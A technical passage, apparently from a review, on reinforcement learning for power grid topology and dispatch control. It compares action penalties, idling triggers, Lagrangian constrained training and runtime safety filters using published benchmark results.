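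For topology actions, studies count switchings and measure the distance from the reference configuration, in which all the equipment at each substation connects to the same busbar. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei et al., 2025) defines the distance as the number of substations that differ from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak et al., 2023) counts the line ends that would have to move back to restore it. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a policy that splits one substation on Monday and leaves it split all week has switched only once, but the grid has been away from the reference all that time. The share of steps in which the policy takes no action is the simplest measure and the easiest to misread, since a policy can also do nothing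 while the grid is insecure.

### Why trained policies act needlessly

Often the reward does not discourage unnecessary actions. Suppose bus B had two identical generators instead of one. Shifting 10 MW from one to the other and back would change neither the cost nor any line flow, so the reward would be the same whether the policy did this all day or never. Rewards for topology control have the same problem. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys agents built mainly for the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions. Most of the rewards it lists depend on line loadings or energy losses, and only a few include a term that favours idling or staying near the reference.

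Exploration bonuses reward a policy for varying its actions. In SAC, the bonus is proportional to the entropy of the policy's choices, which is highest when it picks every action equally often. With 50 actions, the maximum entropy is ln 50, or about 3.9. Marchesini and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.2, so the bonus could reach 0.78 points per step. With their weights for topology tasks, the loading and cost terms of the reward span only 0.9 points. If the coefficient stayed at 0.2 throughout training, the bonus could outweigh most differences in reward between a good action and a pointless one. A policy choosing at random among 50 actions, one of which is to do nothing, would act in 98 per cent of steps.

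Noise in the observations causes further unnecessary actions. When two arrangements of a substation are almost equally good, the policy's scores for them may differ by only a thousandth, so a small measurement error can reverse their order and the grid switches back and forth between them. Policies with continuous actions have the same weakness. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that, in a simulated robot swimming task with random observation noise, the policy trained without smoothing varied its actions at higher frequencies than the smoothed ones.

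### What they cost

Wear is the least certain drawback. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) write in *Power Grid Topology Control* that many circuit breakers last for tens of thousands of operations. A breaker rated for 20,000 operations would last about 27 years at two a day, but only 69 days at one every five minutes. Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers still debate how often operators can safely switch each component. Han and colleagues also point out that frequent switching makes the changeover between configurations a control problem of its own.

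Needless redispatch costs money directly. When real demand or wind differs from the forecast, the operator pays generators to ramp up or down at prices that differ from the day-ahead price, and *Integrated Learning and Optimization to Control Load Demand and Wind Generation* (2025) treats these extra payments as the quantity to minimise. In the two-line grid without wind, suppose a policy alternates between the cheapest secure dispatch and one with 10 MW more from B. For half of the day, B then replaces cheaper power from A, which adds 10 MW × 12 h × $40/MWh = $4,800 to the day's cost.

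Operators' attention is limited too. In the control-room assistant that Fuxjäger and colleagues built, the agent proposes a ranked list of actions, and a person checks them in a simulation and confirms one. A policy that proposed a change at every step would require 288 such decisions a day. The 2021 "Learning to Run a Power Network" competition similarly let agents call for human help only within an attention budget.

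### Putting a price on movement

The simplest remedy is to penalize actions in the reward. Papadopoulos and colleagues give their nine-bus agent an idle action and subtract 0.02 points for every megawatt it redispatches. They also subtract 0.5 points per step for each overload that a single line outage would cause, so redispatching up to 25 MW is worthwhile if it removes one such overload for one step. Moving 10 MW back and forth loses 0.2 points per step and earns nothing. They did not train an agent without the redispatch penalty, so their results don't show how much movement it prevented.

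The size of the penalty for acting is hard to choose. The winner of the 2023 competition used a reward that gives 4 points for every step without an action. Reducing the highest line loading from 1.2 to 0.8 gains 1.6 points per step, so acting increases the total reward only if the relief lasts at least three steps or prevents something worse, such as a blackout.

Smoothness penalties act on the policy network itself. During training, the program adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between consecutive actions,

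$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s_{t+1})-\pi(s_t)\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets its weight. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this term also limits how much the actions can differ, on average, between states that lead to the same next state. This makes the policy less sensitive to noisy observations, although the penalty never mentions noise. They increase $\lambda$ gradually, so that the policy learns its task before training smooths its actions.

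Penalizing the difference between consecutive actions discourages useful ramps in dispatch as much as useless alternation. A plant that climbs by 10 MW per step all morning receives the same penalty per step as one that alternates up and down by 10 MW. The second difference, $a_{t+1}-2a_t+a_{t-1}$, distinguishes them because it is zero for the steady climb and has a magnitude of 20 MW for the alternation. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) includes a second-difference term to suppress rapid oscillations in its control policies.

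Most of this research comes from robotics, where smoother control can reduce performance. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, removing the smoothness penalties from the reward improved the robot's success at following new movements but made its actions much less steady. On a grid, a strong penalty could slow the response to a sudden loss of wind. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) addresses this by penalizing its storage controllers for rapid changes in power but putting a far larger weight on frequency deviations.

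### Dead bands and cooldowns

Another approach discards small actions without changing the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (2022) describes a controller that disconnects customer demand after a fault. In one test, it kept disconnecting small amounts until about 200 seconds after the fault. Ignoring every command below 10 MW limited its actions to a brief period after the fault.

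A dead band like this can block useful corrections and even create the alternation it should prevent. For example, suppose the store that loses 5 MW because of a steady scheduling error is corrected by one twelfth of its shortfall per hour. With a 10 MW dead band, the correction doesn't start until the store is 120 MWh below its target. It then starts at 10 MW, brings the shortfall just under 120 MWh within one step, and stops. Five minutes later the shortfall is back above 120 MWh and the correction starts again. The generators alternate by 10 MW every five minutes, which adds up to 2,880 MW a day. Using separate levels for starting and stopping solves this. If the correction, once started, continues until it has shrunk to 6 MW, the cycle takes about 29 hours instead of ten minutes.

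Cooldowns limit the damage from repeated switching but don't distinguish useful actions from useless ones. A three-step cooldown still allows up to 96 changes a day at one substation. After a needless switch, the cooldown also prevents the policy from using that substation if a line fails within the next 15 minutes.

### Idling below a loading threshold

Nearly all the agents in the competitions use a cruder rule, under which the program does nothing, without running the policy, while every line's loading stays below a threshold. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, the thresholds range from 0.6 to 1.0 and average 0.93. The paper's own tests on a 14-bus grid give the clearest evidence that many actions of trained policies are unnecessary. The table shows results, averaged over five training runs, for PPO policies trained with a threshold of 0.95 and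 then run at four thresholds without further training.

| Threshold during the test | Time steps survived | Different actions used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19% | 64 |
| 0.90 | 67% | 47 |
| 0.95 | 87% | 28 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 17 |

The policies are the same in every row, so the improvement comes from the program stopping them from acting in some states. Many of the removed actions did harm by shortening the run. Part of the damage at 0.80 probably occurs because the policies were never trained on lightly loaded states. But even policies trained at 0.80 survived only 45 per cent of steps when tested at 0.80, compared with 76 per cent when tested at 0.99.

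Marchesini and colleagues compared two such rules in *RL2Grid*. The idle rule does nothing while all loadings are below 95 per cent. Under the same condition, the recovery rule returns the grid to its reference configuration one substation per step, starting with the substation that differs most from it. The table gives survival rates for PPO with the easiest list of 50 topology actions.

| Test grid in *RL2Grid* | No rule | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
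|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, with maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 buses, with maintenance and random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, with maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 buses, with maintenance, random line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the 14-bus grid, idling raised PPO's survival rate from 0.74 to 0.99 and DQN's from 0.07 to 0.86. On the three larger grids, no combination of algorithm and rule passed 0.29, or about eight days of a month. Needless switching was therefore the main problem on the small grid, but on the large ones the policies also chose badly when a line was close to its limit. The rules slowed the simulation, so policies using them trained on fewer steps within the fixed computing time, which may have hurt their performance.

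All three algorithms tested did better with idling on the 14-bus grid and with recovery on the larger grids. A likely reason is that changes accumulate over a long run on a large grid, and a grid with many split substations has fewer paths left for power when a line fails.

Recovery can also cause unnecessary actions. Suppose a line's loading is 0.97 in the reference configuration and 0.85 after the policy splits a substation. The program then classifies the grid as safe and undoes the split, the loading returns to 0.97, and the policy acts again. Many competition agents reduce this risk by returning to the reference only when loading is below a lower threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.9, or by simulating the reversal before making it. The agent that won in 2022 also waits a minimum time between reversals.

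### What the trigger should measure

These results come from simulations that end in a blackout, not at the first breach of N-1 security. An operator whose grid must survive the loss of any line needs a different trigger. In the two-line grid, for example, the dispatch is insecure when there is no wind and all 150 MW come from A, although each line's loading is only 0.75. A 95 per cent trigger would activate the policy only when A delivered 190 MW, more than the total demand. Under the idle rule, the policy would therefore stay inactive in every step, and the insecure dispatch would continue until a line failed.

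Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would fix this example but not the rule, because the margin that a line needs depends on how much flow it would pick up from others. The trigger has to measure loading after the worst outage:

$$\rho^{\text{sec}} = \max_{k,\;\ell\neq k} \frac{|F_k + L_{k\ell}F_\ell|}{r_k^{C}}$$

In the two-line grid, $\rho^{\text{sec}}$ is A's output divided by 100 MW. A threshold of 0.95 is still wrong for redispatch, because the cheapest secure dispatch runs A at exactly 100 MW, where $\rho^{\text{sec}}$ is 1, and the trigger would call the policy at every step. The trigger should instead depend on what would happen if the policy idled. If demand at B is about to rise by 5 MW and B's output stays fixed, A will have to deliver 105 MW and $\rho^{\text{sec}}$ will reach 1.05, so the policy should act. If demand is about to fall by 5 MW, idling is secure, but reducing B's output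 instead of A's would save 200 dollars an hour. A good trigger for redispatch therefore compares that saving with the cost of moving the generators.

The forecast used for the trigger has to cover the time the slowest correction takes. If B can change by 20 MW per step and wind output may drop by 50 MW, the forecast has to cover three steps, or 15 minutes.

A trigger for dispatch has to include generator limits, ramping room and the state of charge along with $\rho^{\text{sec}}$. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared their agents with a baseline that stays idle unless a line is overloaded or would be after a single line outage. Its average return was −7.2, against 51 to 53 for agents trained on thermal security alone. The baseline did worse mainly because it left changes in demand to the slack generator, the plant that automatically covers any remaining imbalance, until that generator exceeded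 its limits. A battery that absorbs the imbalance can drift to its limit in the same way, as the store did in the test by Hu and colleagues.

### Trading switching against loading

A fixed penalty or threshold sets in advance how much switching is acceptable for a given reduction in loading. Some researchers instead compute several solutions and let the operator choose. Fuxjäger and colleagues did this in 2023 with a single preference parameter, which they tested on a 118-bus grid over 246 simulated days with congestion. At the middle setting, the agent used 57 per cent as many switchings as a switching-only plan and 20 per cent as much redispatch as a redispatch-only plan, and it left less congestion than either. A modest amount of redispatch could thus replace much of the switching in the switching-only plan.

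Two studies from 2025 treat the objectives separately. In one, Lautenbacher and colleagues trained PPO policies on a five-bus grid with three rewards, for line loading, distance from the reference and switching frequency. Each policy weights the rewards differently, and an outer algorithm picks the next weights to try where it expects the largest improvement. The resulting policies show that the objectives conflict. Reducing line loadings further requires some switching, and policies that switch less often can stay away from the reference for longer.

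The policies trained on several rewards also kept the grid running longer than one trained on line loading alone. With up to two random line disconnections a day, they kept it running for 98 per cent of a week, against 59 per cent for the line-loading policy. This comparison favours them, because the researchers selected the longest-lasting policy from each set but had only a single line-loading policy. The test used only two scenarios, and the selected policies did slightly better with moderate line failures than with none, which suggests that chance strongly affects the figures.

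El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, used historical data from the grid operator TenneT for 1,659 substations. They sought to minimise both the highest loading after any single outage during the day and the number of times the grid's configuration changes. A trained agent proposes a configuration for each hour. For each permitted number of changes, a search then chooses when to adopt the proposals to minimise the worst loading. The operator receives a set of plans in four to seven minutes and can see how much each additional change would reduce the loading.

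A day counts as solved if at least one plan keeps the loading below 1 all day after any single outage. The method solved all 31 test days from the same period as the training data and more than 75 per cent of 181 later days. The plans use hourly steps and a linear power-flow model, and no configuration changes more than three substations, so the study addresses day-ahead planning rather than five-minute dispatch. However, its measure of loading is the one needed in the two-line example.

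## Training a policy to respect limits

A trigger based on $\rho^{\text{sec}}$ detects an insecure dispatch, but the policy still has to choose a secure one. The simplest way to train it to do so is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a dispatch breaks a limit.

### How large a fixed penalty has to be

In the two-line grid without wind, insecure dispatch saves 2,000 dollars an hour. If the penalty is 1,500 dollars an hour, insecure dispatch is still 500 dollars cheaper, so successful training will produce a policy that chooses it. With $w$ MW of wind, up to 50, the saving falls to 40 × (50 − $w$) dollars an hour, which equals the penalty at 12.5 MW. The policy therefore breaks the limit only when there is less wind than that, which is also when A sends the most power over the lines. A test during a windy week wouldn't reveal the problem.

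A flat penalty also gives the policy no reason to keep a violation small, because the penalty is the same whether A delivers 101 or 150 MW. A penalty per megawatt of overload avoids this, but in the example it has to exceed the difference between the generators' prices, which is 40 dollars. If B's price rises to 200 dollars per MWh in a cold spell, the penalty has to exceed 180. On a larger network, moving 1 MW of generation from one plant to another may relieve a line by only 0.1 MW. Removing 1 MW of overload then takes 10 MW of redispatch, so a price difference of 40 dollars requires a penalty above 400. A fixed penalty has to exceed the highest such value the policy will ever meet, which nobody knows in advance.

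A very large penalty can make the policy too cautious. Training adds random noise to the actions, and if the noise has a standard deviation of 5 MW, a policy that aims for exactly 100 MW from A exceeds the limit half the time. To avoid the penalty, it learns to aim perhaps 15 MW lower. That margin costs 15 × 40 = 600 dollars an hour, and it remains after training, when the noise is gone.

### A penalty that adjusts during training

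Constrained reinforcement learning searches for the right penalty instead of fixing it beforehand. At each step the simulator returns the reward and, separately, a violation cost $c$, for example the megawatts of overload that the worst outage would cause. The task becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and violation cost, and $d$ is the violation budget. The usual method combines them in a Lagrangian,

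$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

and looks for the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ when the multiplier $\lambda$ takes its least favourable value. For a policy that exceeds the budget, a large enough $\lambda$ pushes $\mathcal{L}$ as low as one likes, so such a policy can't win. For a policy within the budget, the least favourable value is $\lambda=0$, where $\mathcal{L}$ equals the reward. The winner is therefore the best policy that keeps to the budget.

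Training alternates between two updates. The policy update treats $\lambda$ as a fixed price and uses an ordinary algorithm such as PPO to improve the combined reward $r-\lambda c$. The multiplier update then raises the price if violations exceed the budget and lowers it if they don't:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. In the two-line grid, $\lambda$ has to find the value of 40 dollars per megawatt by itself.

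Suppose there is no wind, $c$ is A's output above 100 MW, both totals are hourly averages, the budget is 5 MW and $\eta$ is 0.1. While $\lambda$ is below 40, the best policy runs A at 150 MW. The overload is 50 MW, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 × (50 − 5) = 4.5 per round and reaches 40.5 after nine rounds. The best policy then runs A at 100 MW. With no overload, $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per round, soon drops below 40, and the policy goes back to 150 MW. From then on, the policy is insecure in about one round out of ten. The average overload across all rounds is 5 MW, exactly the budget, but each individual policy either is secure or overloads the surviving line by 50 MW. The round in which training stops determines which kind of policy it produces.

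### Delay and rare violations

Real training adds a delay to this oscillation because a neural network changes only a little with each update, so $\lambda$ keeps rising while the policy is still moving towards the limit. With the numbers above, an overshoot of 10 dollars takes 20 rounds to reverse, during which the high multiplier favours a policy that is too cautious. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) attribute the instability of such methods to the multiplier's sensitivity to the changing balance between reward and violations in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*.

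A zero budget removes the oscillation in the example. The violation cost is never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls. It stops rising a little above 40, and the policy stays secure. But if some violations are unavoidable, for instance when a line failure causes an overload whatever the policy does, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the reward loses all influence on training.

Once violations become rare, training provides few examples for updating the multiplier and the policy. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of five power-system tasks, updates its transmission policy after every batch of 12,288 simulated steps (256 grids running for 48 half-hours each). A violation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step would occur about 1.2 times per batch on average, and 29 per cent of batches would contain none.

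In another of their tasks, on a 33-bus distribution network, the policy cuts or postpones the demand of six customers to reduce power losses. The violation cost counts the buses whose voltage leaves its permitted band.

| Training method in *PowerZooJax*, 33 buses | Voltage violations per half-hour | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.207 | none |
| PPO, losses only | 0.0003 | about a third |
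| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.017 | about a sixth |

The constrained policy caused about 50 times as many violations as the unconstrained one and saved half as much energy. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the sparse signal, which left the constrained policy overcautious. The task also had little need for a constraint. Ordinary training removed nearly all the violations, probably because lower demand both reduces losses and raises sagging voltages.

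For N-1 security, the cost signal need not be rare. The simulator can compute $\rho^{\text{sec}}$ at every step from the outage factors, so an insecure dispatch produces a cost immediately. If the simulator counts only actual overloads, the policy gets no feedback on security until a line fails.

### What a violation budget permits

A policy that may leave the grid insecure for 1 per cent of the time can do so for about 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The best policy under this limit uses the hours in which insecurity saves the most money. In the two-line grid these are the calmest hours, and each saves 2,000 dollars, for a yearly total of about 175,000 dollars. They are also the hours in which losing a line does the most damage.

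The N-1 rule does not allow such a budget, because it applies at every moment, regardless of how likely a failure is or how much it costs to prevent insecure hours. A cost–benefit analysis might reject that expense. If each of the two lines fails once a year at a random moment, the chance that a failure falls in an insecure hour is about 2 per cent a year, and avoiding that risk costs 175,000 dollars annually. But failures are not spread at random, because storms and heat waves cause many of them.

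Su and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A cumulative constraint limits an expected total. A probabilistic constraint requires the total to stay under a threshold in a chosen share of runs, such as 99 per cent. This rules out a policy that offsets frequent terrible days with many perfect ones, but still allows one terrible day in a hundred. An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step. They note that a cumulative constraint suits some voltage or line limits, which operators may allow to be exceeded briefly, but that most grid limits are instantaneous. Lagrangian training encourages a policy to meet instantaneous limits but can't guarantee that it will. For guarantees, they point to methods that change or block the policy's actions.

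In theory, a zero budget rules out violations, because costs that are never negative can have an expected sum of zero only if every cost is zero. In practice, this depends on whether training actually brings the expected sum to zero.

### The 118-bus transmission task

Pan and colleagues tested this on a 118-bus grid with 54 generators and 186 lines. Each episode covers one day in half-hour steps. For every generator, the policy outputs an on/off request and a preference that shifts the generator's apparent cost. The simulator enforces ramp limits and minimum running times, then solves a linear dispatch problem to set each generator's output. They trained the policy on British demand, wind and solar data from April to December 2025 and tested it on data from January to March 2026. The policy also received the exact total demand for the next two hours, which no real operator has.

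The researchers measured two violations, the megawatts by which flows exceed line limits and the shortfall of running capacity below demand plus a 5 per cent reserve margin. They trained PPO on operating cost alone and a Lagrangian version with a limit of zero on both violations, each for 20 million steps from five random starting points. They compared the two with a merit-order rule and an all-on rule. The merit-order rule starts the cheapest generators first until their capacity covers demand plus the margin, and ignores line limits. The all-on rule keeps every generator running. They then ran two stress tests without retraining, one with all line limits cut to 85 per cent and one with demand raised by 15 per cent.

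| Test | Method | Cost (million pounds a day) | Half-hours with an overload | Half-hours with a reserve shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | PPO | 1.58 | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| Normal | Merit order | 2.89 | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| Normal | PPO with a Lagrangian | 3.50 | 5.9% | 0 |
| Normal | All on | 4.34 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Tighter lines | PPO | 1.57 | 49.3% | 5.5% |
| Tighter lines | Merit order | 2.89 | 33.7% | 1.0% |
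| Tighter lines | PPO with a Lagrangian | 3.50 | 15.6% | 0 |
| Tighter lines | All on | 4.34 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Higher demand | PPO | 1.82 | 41.2% | 8.9% |
| Higher demand | Merit order | 3.31 | 16.8% | 1.8% |
| Higher demand | PPO with a Lagrangian | 3.78 | 8.9% | 0 |
| Higher demand | All on | 4.68 | 7.5% | 0 |

The unconstrained policy is cheap to run because its reward doesn't penalize overloads, missing reserves or unserved demand. The reward contains only fuel, start-up and no-load costs (what a generator spends just to stay running), multiplied by a scaling factor. For a similar task, the reward in *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) includes penalties for unserved demand and reserve shortfalls. In the runs by Pan and colleagues, the unconstrained policy's operating cost fell during training while overloads and shortfalls became more frequent.

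The Lagrangian version removed every reserve shortfall and five sixths of the overloaded half-hours, but it exceeded its budget of zero, still overloading a line in nearly three half-hours a day. The remaining overloads were small. Summed over lines and half-hours, they averaged 1.76 MW a day, or about 0.6 MW per affected half-hour, against 248 MW a day for the unconstrained policy. Some may come from the simulator, whose dispatch solver stops after a fixed 200 iterations. The all-on rule also overloaded lines in 3.5 per cent of half-hours.

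This improvement cost 1.92 million pounds a day, more than the unconstrained policy's total operating cost. If all of that money went towards removing overloads, each megawatt of overload removed for half an hour would cost about 7,800 pounds. Some of it pays for reserves, but a figure this high suggests that the constrained policy runs far more plant than security requires. The comparison does not include an optimiser, which could show the true cost of meeting both limits.

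The constrained policy did outperform a mix of the two rules at the same cost. Running merit order on 58 per cent of days and all generators on the rest would also cost 3.50 million pounds, but it would cause occasional reserve shortfalls and overloads in about 8.7 per cent of half-hours, compared with 5.9 per cent under the policy. The policy also beat the corresponding mixes in both stress tests.

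However, tighter lines raised the policy's overload rate from 5.9 to 15.6 per cent, while that of the all-on rule rose only from 3.5 to 5.0 per cent. The policy's cost stayed at 3.50 million pounds, so it seems to have run much the same plants as before and done little to make up for the lost capacity. Training with a budget of zero does not reward a policy for staying further below a limit that it already meets.

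None of these figures measures N-1 security, because the task counts overloads only while every line is in service. The budgets also vary between versions of the benchmark. The documentation of the companion Python software, PowerZooJax's *TSO*, lists a threshold of 5 for reserve shortfalls instead of zero.

### Where constrained training made things worse

In *RL2Grid*, the benchmark with month-long episodes, Marchesini and colleagues trained two versions of Lagrangian PPO on the 14-bus grid with the easiest list of 50 topology actions. One version constrained unserved demand and islanding, the splitting of the grid into separate parts. The other constrained overloads, counting each overloaded line at each step and each line that had tripped because of an overload. Both versions kept the grid running for less time than plain PPO, had more severe overloads, and often exceeded their constraint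 limits. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the overall task harder to learn.

The budgets are unclear. The description of the constraints gives a threshold of zero for unserved demand and islanding, but the list of training settings gives zero for overloads and 50 for unserved demand and islanding. The list probably has the labels swapped, because unserved demand or islanding ends the episode, so the cost could never reach 50. A budget of 50 for overloads allows one overloaded line for a little over four hours in a month. A tripped line that stays out uses up the budget in the same time.

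Several differences from the 118-bus task probably contributed to the opposite result. In *PowerZooJax*, a solver looks for a low-cost dispatch within the line limits after every action, the policy can always become safer by running more generators, and an overload has no later consequences. In *RL2Grid*, the policy's switching decisions act directly on the grid, no one kind of action is always safer, and an overloaded line soon trips and then keeps adding to the violation total. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic's violation estimates reach less than an hour ahead, so they give little warning. Totaling violations over the episode also favors policies that let the grid collapse early, because a failed grid accumulates no more violations.

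The baselines also differ. In *RL2Grid*, the unconstrained policy's reward falls when lines are overloaded, and the reward includes a fixed penalty for disconnected lines that applies only in the unconstrained tasks. The Lagrangian version was therefore compared with a fixed-penalty method there, whereas on the 118-bus grid it was compared with a policy that received no penalty for violations. Pan and colleagues did not train a 118-bus policy with a fixed penalty, so their result doesn't show that an adjusting multiplier is better than a well-chosen constant.

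Where they did compare the Lagrangian multiplier with a fixed penalty, the fixed penalty led to fewer violations. On a 141-bus distribution network with twelve separately controlled batteries, solar inverters and flexible customers, they narrowed the permitted voltage band after training. Policies with a fixed voltage penalty then had violations in 4.91 half-hours a day, and doubling the penalty didn't change that number. The Lagrangian version had violations in 7.94, not much better than the 8.73 without any control. Across these experiments, the multiplier reduced violations only on the 118-bus grid, where saving money conflicted strongly with the limits and the policy it was compared with had no penalty for breaking them.

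### Updates without a multiplier

Some newer algorithms don't use a multiplier. Sauté PPO, which Pan and colleagues included in their 33-bus test, adds the remaining violation budget to the state so that the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. It reduced losses by about a third, like plain PPO, and caused 0.003 violations per half-hour, one-sixth as many as the Lagrangian version. N-1 security requires a budget of zero, which leaves the policy no budget to manage.

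Hao and colleagues published a different approach in November 2026. They replace the violation total with a function that estimates how soon a state will lead to trouble:

$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x')\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, and $s(x)$ is zero if the present state respects every limit and approaches 1 as violations grow. If $s$ took only the values 0 and 1, $F$ would equal the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. In the earlier two-line grid example, the wind drops by 25 MW while generator B is at zero output, and A exceeds its limit one step later. With $\gamma=0.99$, $F$ is therefore 0.99 just before the drop. If B is already running at 10 MW, the drop causes no violation, and $F$ depends only on what comes later. $F$ can therefore signal a danger before any limit is violated, but discounting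 makes the signal nearly zero for slow dangers such as the drifting store.

Their training method, cone-constrained policy optimisation, also changes how the two aims combine. At each update it computes one direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the reward, $g_{\text{task}}$, and another that lowers the average of $F$, $g_{\text{risk}}$. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

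$$g_{\text{task}}^{+}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{\langle g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{risk}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{risk}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{risk}}$$

and likewise for $g_{\text{risk}}^{+}$. The update is a weighted sum of the two corrected directions. All such sums with positive weights form the cone in the method's name, and each of them improves both aims if the step is small enough.

A multiplier does not guarantee that an update will both lower the risk and raise the reward. Suppose that $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{risk}}$ have equal length and the angle between them is 127 degrees (a cosine of −0.6). The combined update $g_{\text{task}}+\lambda g_{\text{risk}}$ lowers the risk only if $\lambda$ is above 0.6, and raises the reward only if $\lambda$ is below 1.67. This range changes during training, so a multiplier that reacts with a delay can easily fall outside it.

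Hao and colleagues proved that, when the directions conflict, one update raises the reward and lowers the risk together, and that repeated updates bring the risk close to its minimum in a finite number of steps. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

- The next state follows with certainty from the present state and the action. On a grid, weather and equipment failures make it random.
- The two directions are exact, whereas training estimates them from samples.
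- Reward and risk change smoothly with the network's weights, and the step size stays below a bound that depends on how sharply they curve. For a large neural network nobody knows that bound.
- For the finite-step result, the risk direction may become small only where the risk is near its minimum, so that training can't get stuck on a plateau. Theory supports this for policies stored as finite tables, but not for neural networks in general.

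Even if all four hold, the second result concerns the lowest risk the policy network can reach, which may be above zero.

Their experiments involve a braking car and four simulated robots, not a power grid. In the braking task, the policy stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and its objective value was on average 1.05 per cent worse than the optimum. Lagrangian PPO failed to stop in time at least once. On the robot tasks, the policy's violation rates ranged from 0.3 to 4.9 per cent, against 3.3 to 48.5 per cent for Lagrangian PPO. That is a large improvement, but a rate of 0.3 per cent over a year's hours would still mean about 26 insecure hours.

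In the two-line grid without wind, the policy controls a single quantity, so whenever A delivers more than 100 MW, the directions for lower cost and lower risk are exactly opposite. The corrected directions are then zero, and the method follows the risk direction alone until A is back at 100 MW. At that point the risk direction is zero, so the next update follows cost alone and pushes A above the limit again. Training would end with A close to 100 MW, either above or below it, at a distance that depends on the step size. To keep A reliably below the limit, the operator would have to train with a slightly lower limit or correct the excess before executing the action.

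## Checking and correcting an action before it is executed

Training may leave the two-line policy slightly above its 100 MW limit. A runtime filter can catch the excess by checking each proposed action against a model of the grid, then accepting, correcting or blocking it. As Su and colleagues point out, any guarantee from such a filter covers only the model, and a real grid never matches its model exactly.

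### Masking impossible actions

Some actions are impossible regardless of the power flows, such as reconnecting a line during its cooldown. A mask marks each action as possible or impossible in the current state. The program sets the scores of impossible actions to minus infinity before converting scores to probabilities, so the policy can't choose them. For generators, the program instead clips each output to the range the plant can reach. If plant B is at zero and can change its output by 20 MW per step, a request for 50 MW becomes 20 MW. Clipping one plant upsets the balance between supply and demand, though, and in the two-line grid plant A has to supply the missing 30 MW.

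*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses a mask on a test grid with 36 substations and 66,978 switching actions. A mask doesn't predict an action's effects, so an action can pass it and still overload a line.

### Simulating an action and vetoing it

The filter catches overloads by simulating the grid one step ahead with the proposed action, and executes the action only if every line loading stays under a threshold. Checking a single proposal takes little compute. Even simulating every candidate took Dogoulis and Cordy's reference controller only 184 milliseconds per step on average. Their own method uses a network trained to predict the highest loading after each action, keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predictions, and takes 0.9 milliseconds. It earned 94.6 per cent of the reference controller's reward, but a wrong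 prediction can drop the best action from the list. Exhaustive search becomes impractical when the filter looks further ahead, because this library already gives about 4.5 billion possible pairs of successive actions.

Gitesh Malik tests a veto of this kind in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The policy may do nothing or disconnect one line. If the simulation predicts a loading above 0.98, the program does nothing instead. The two-level version adds a higher-level policy that chooses switching goals. All runs stop at 200 steps.

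| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid after a forced line outage | Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus grid after a forced line outage | Policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14-bus grid after a forced line outage | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
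| Larger grid, no retraining | Policy with filter | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Malik describes safety here as a runtime invariant, a property that holds at every step whatever the policy does. The filtered runs don't support this, since their peak loading still averaged 1.14 after an outage. This is because the filter falls back on doing nothing without checking whether that is safe, and once an outage has overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The remaining actions all take another line out of service, which only occasionally relieves the overloaded one. The filter can stop the policy from making matters worse, but it cannot raise a plant's output.

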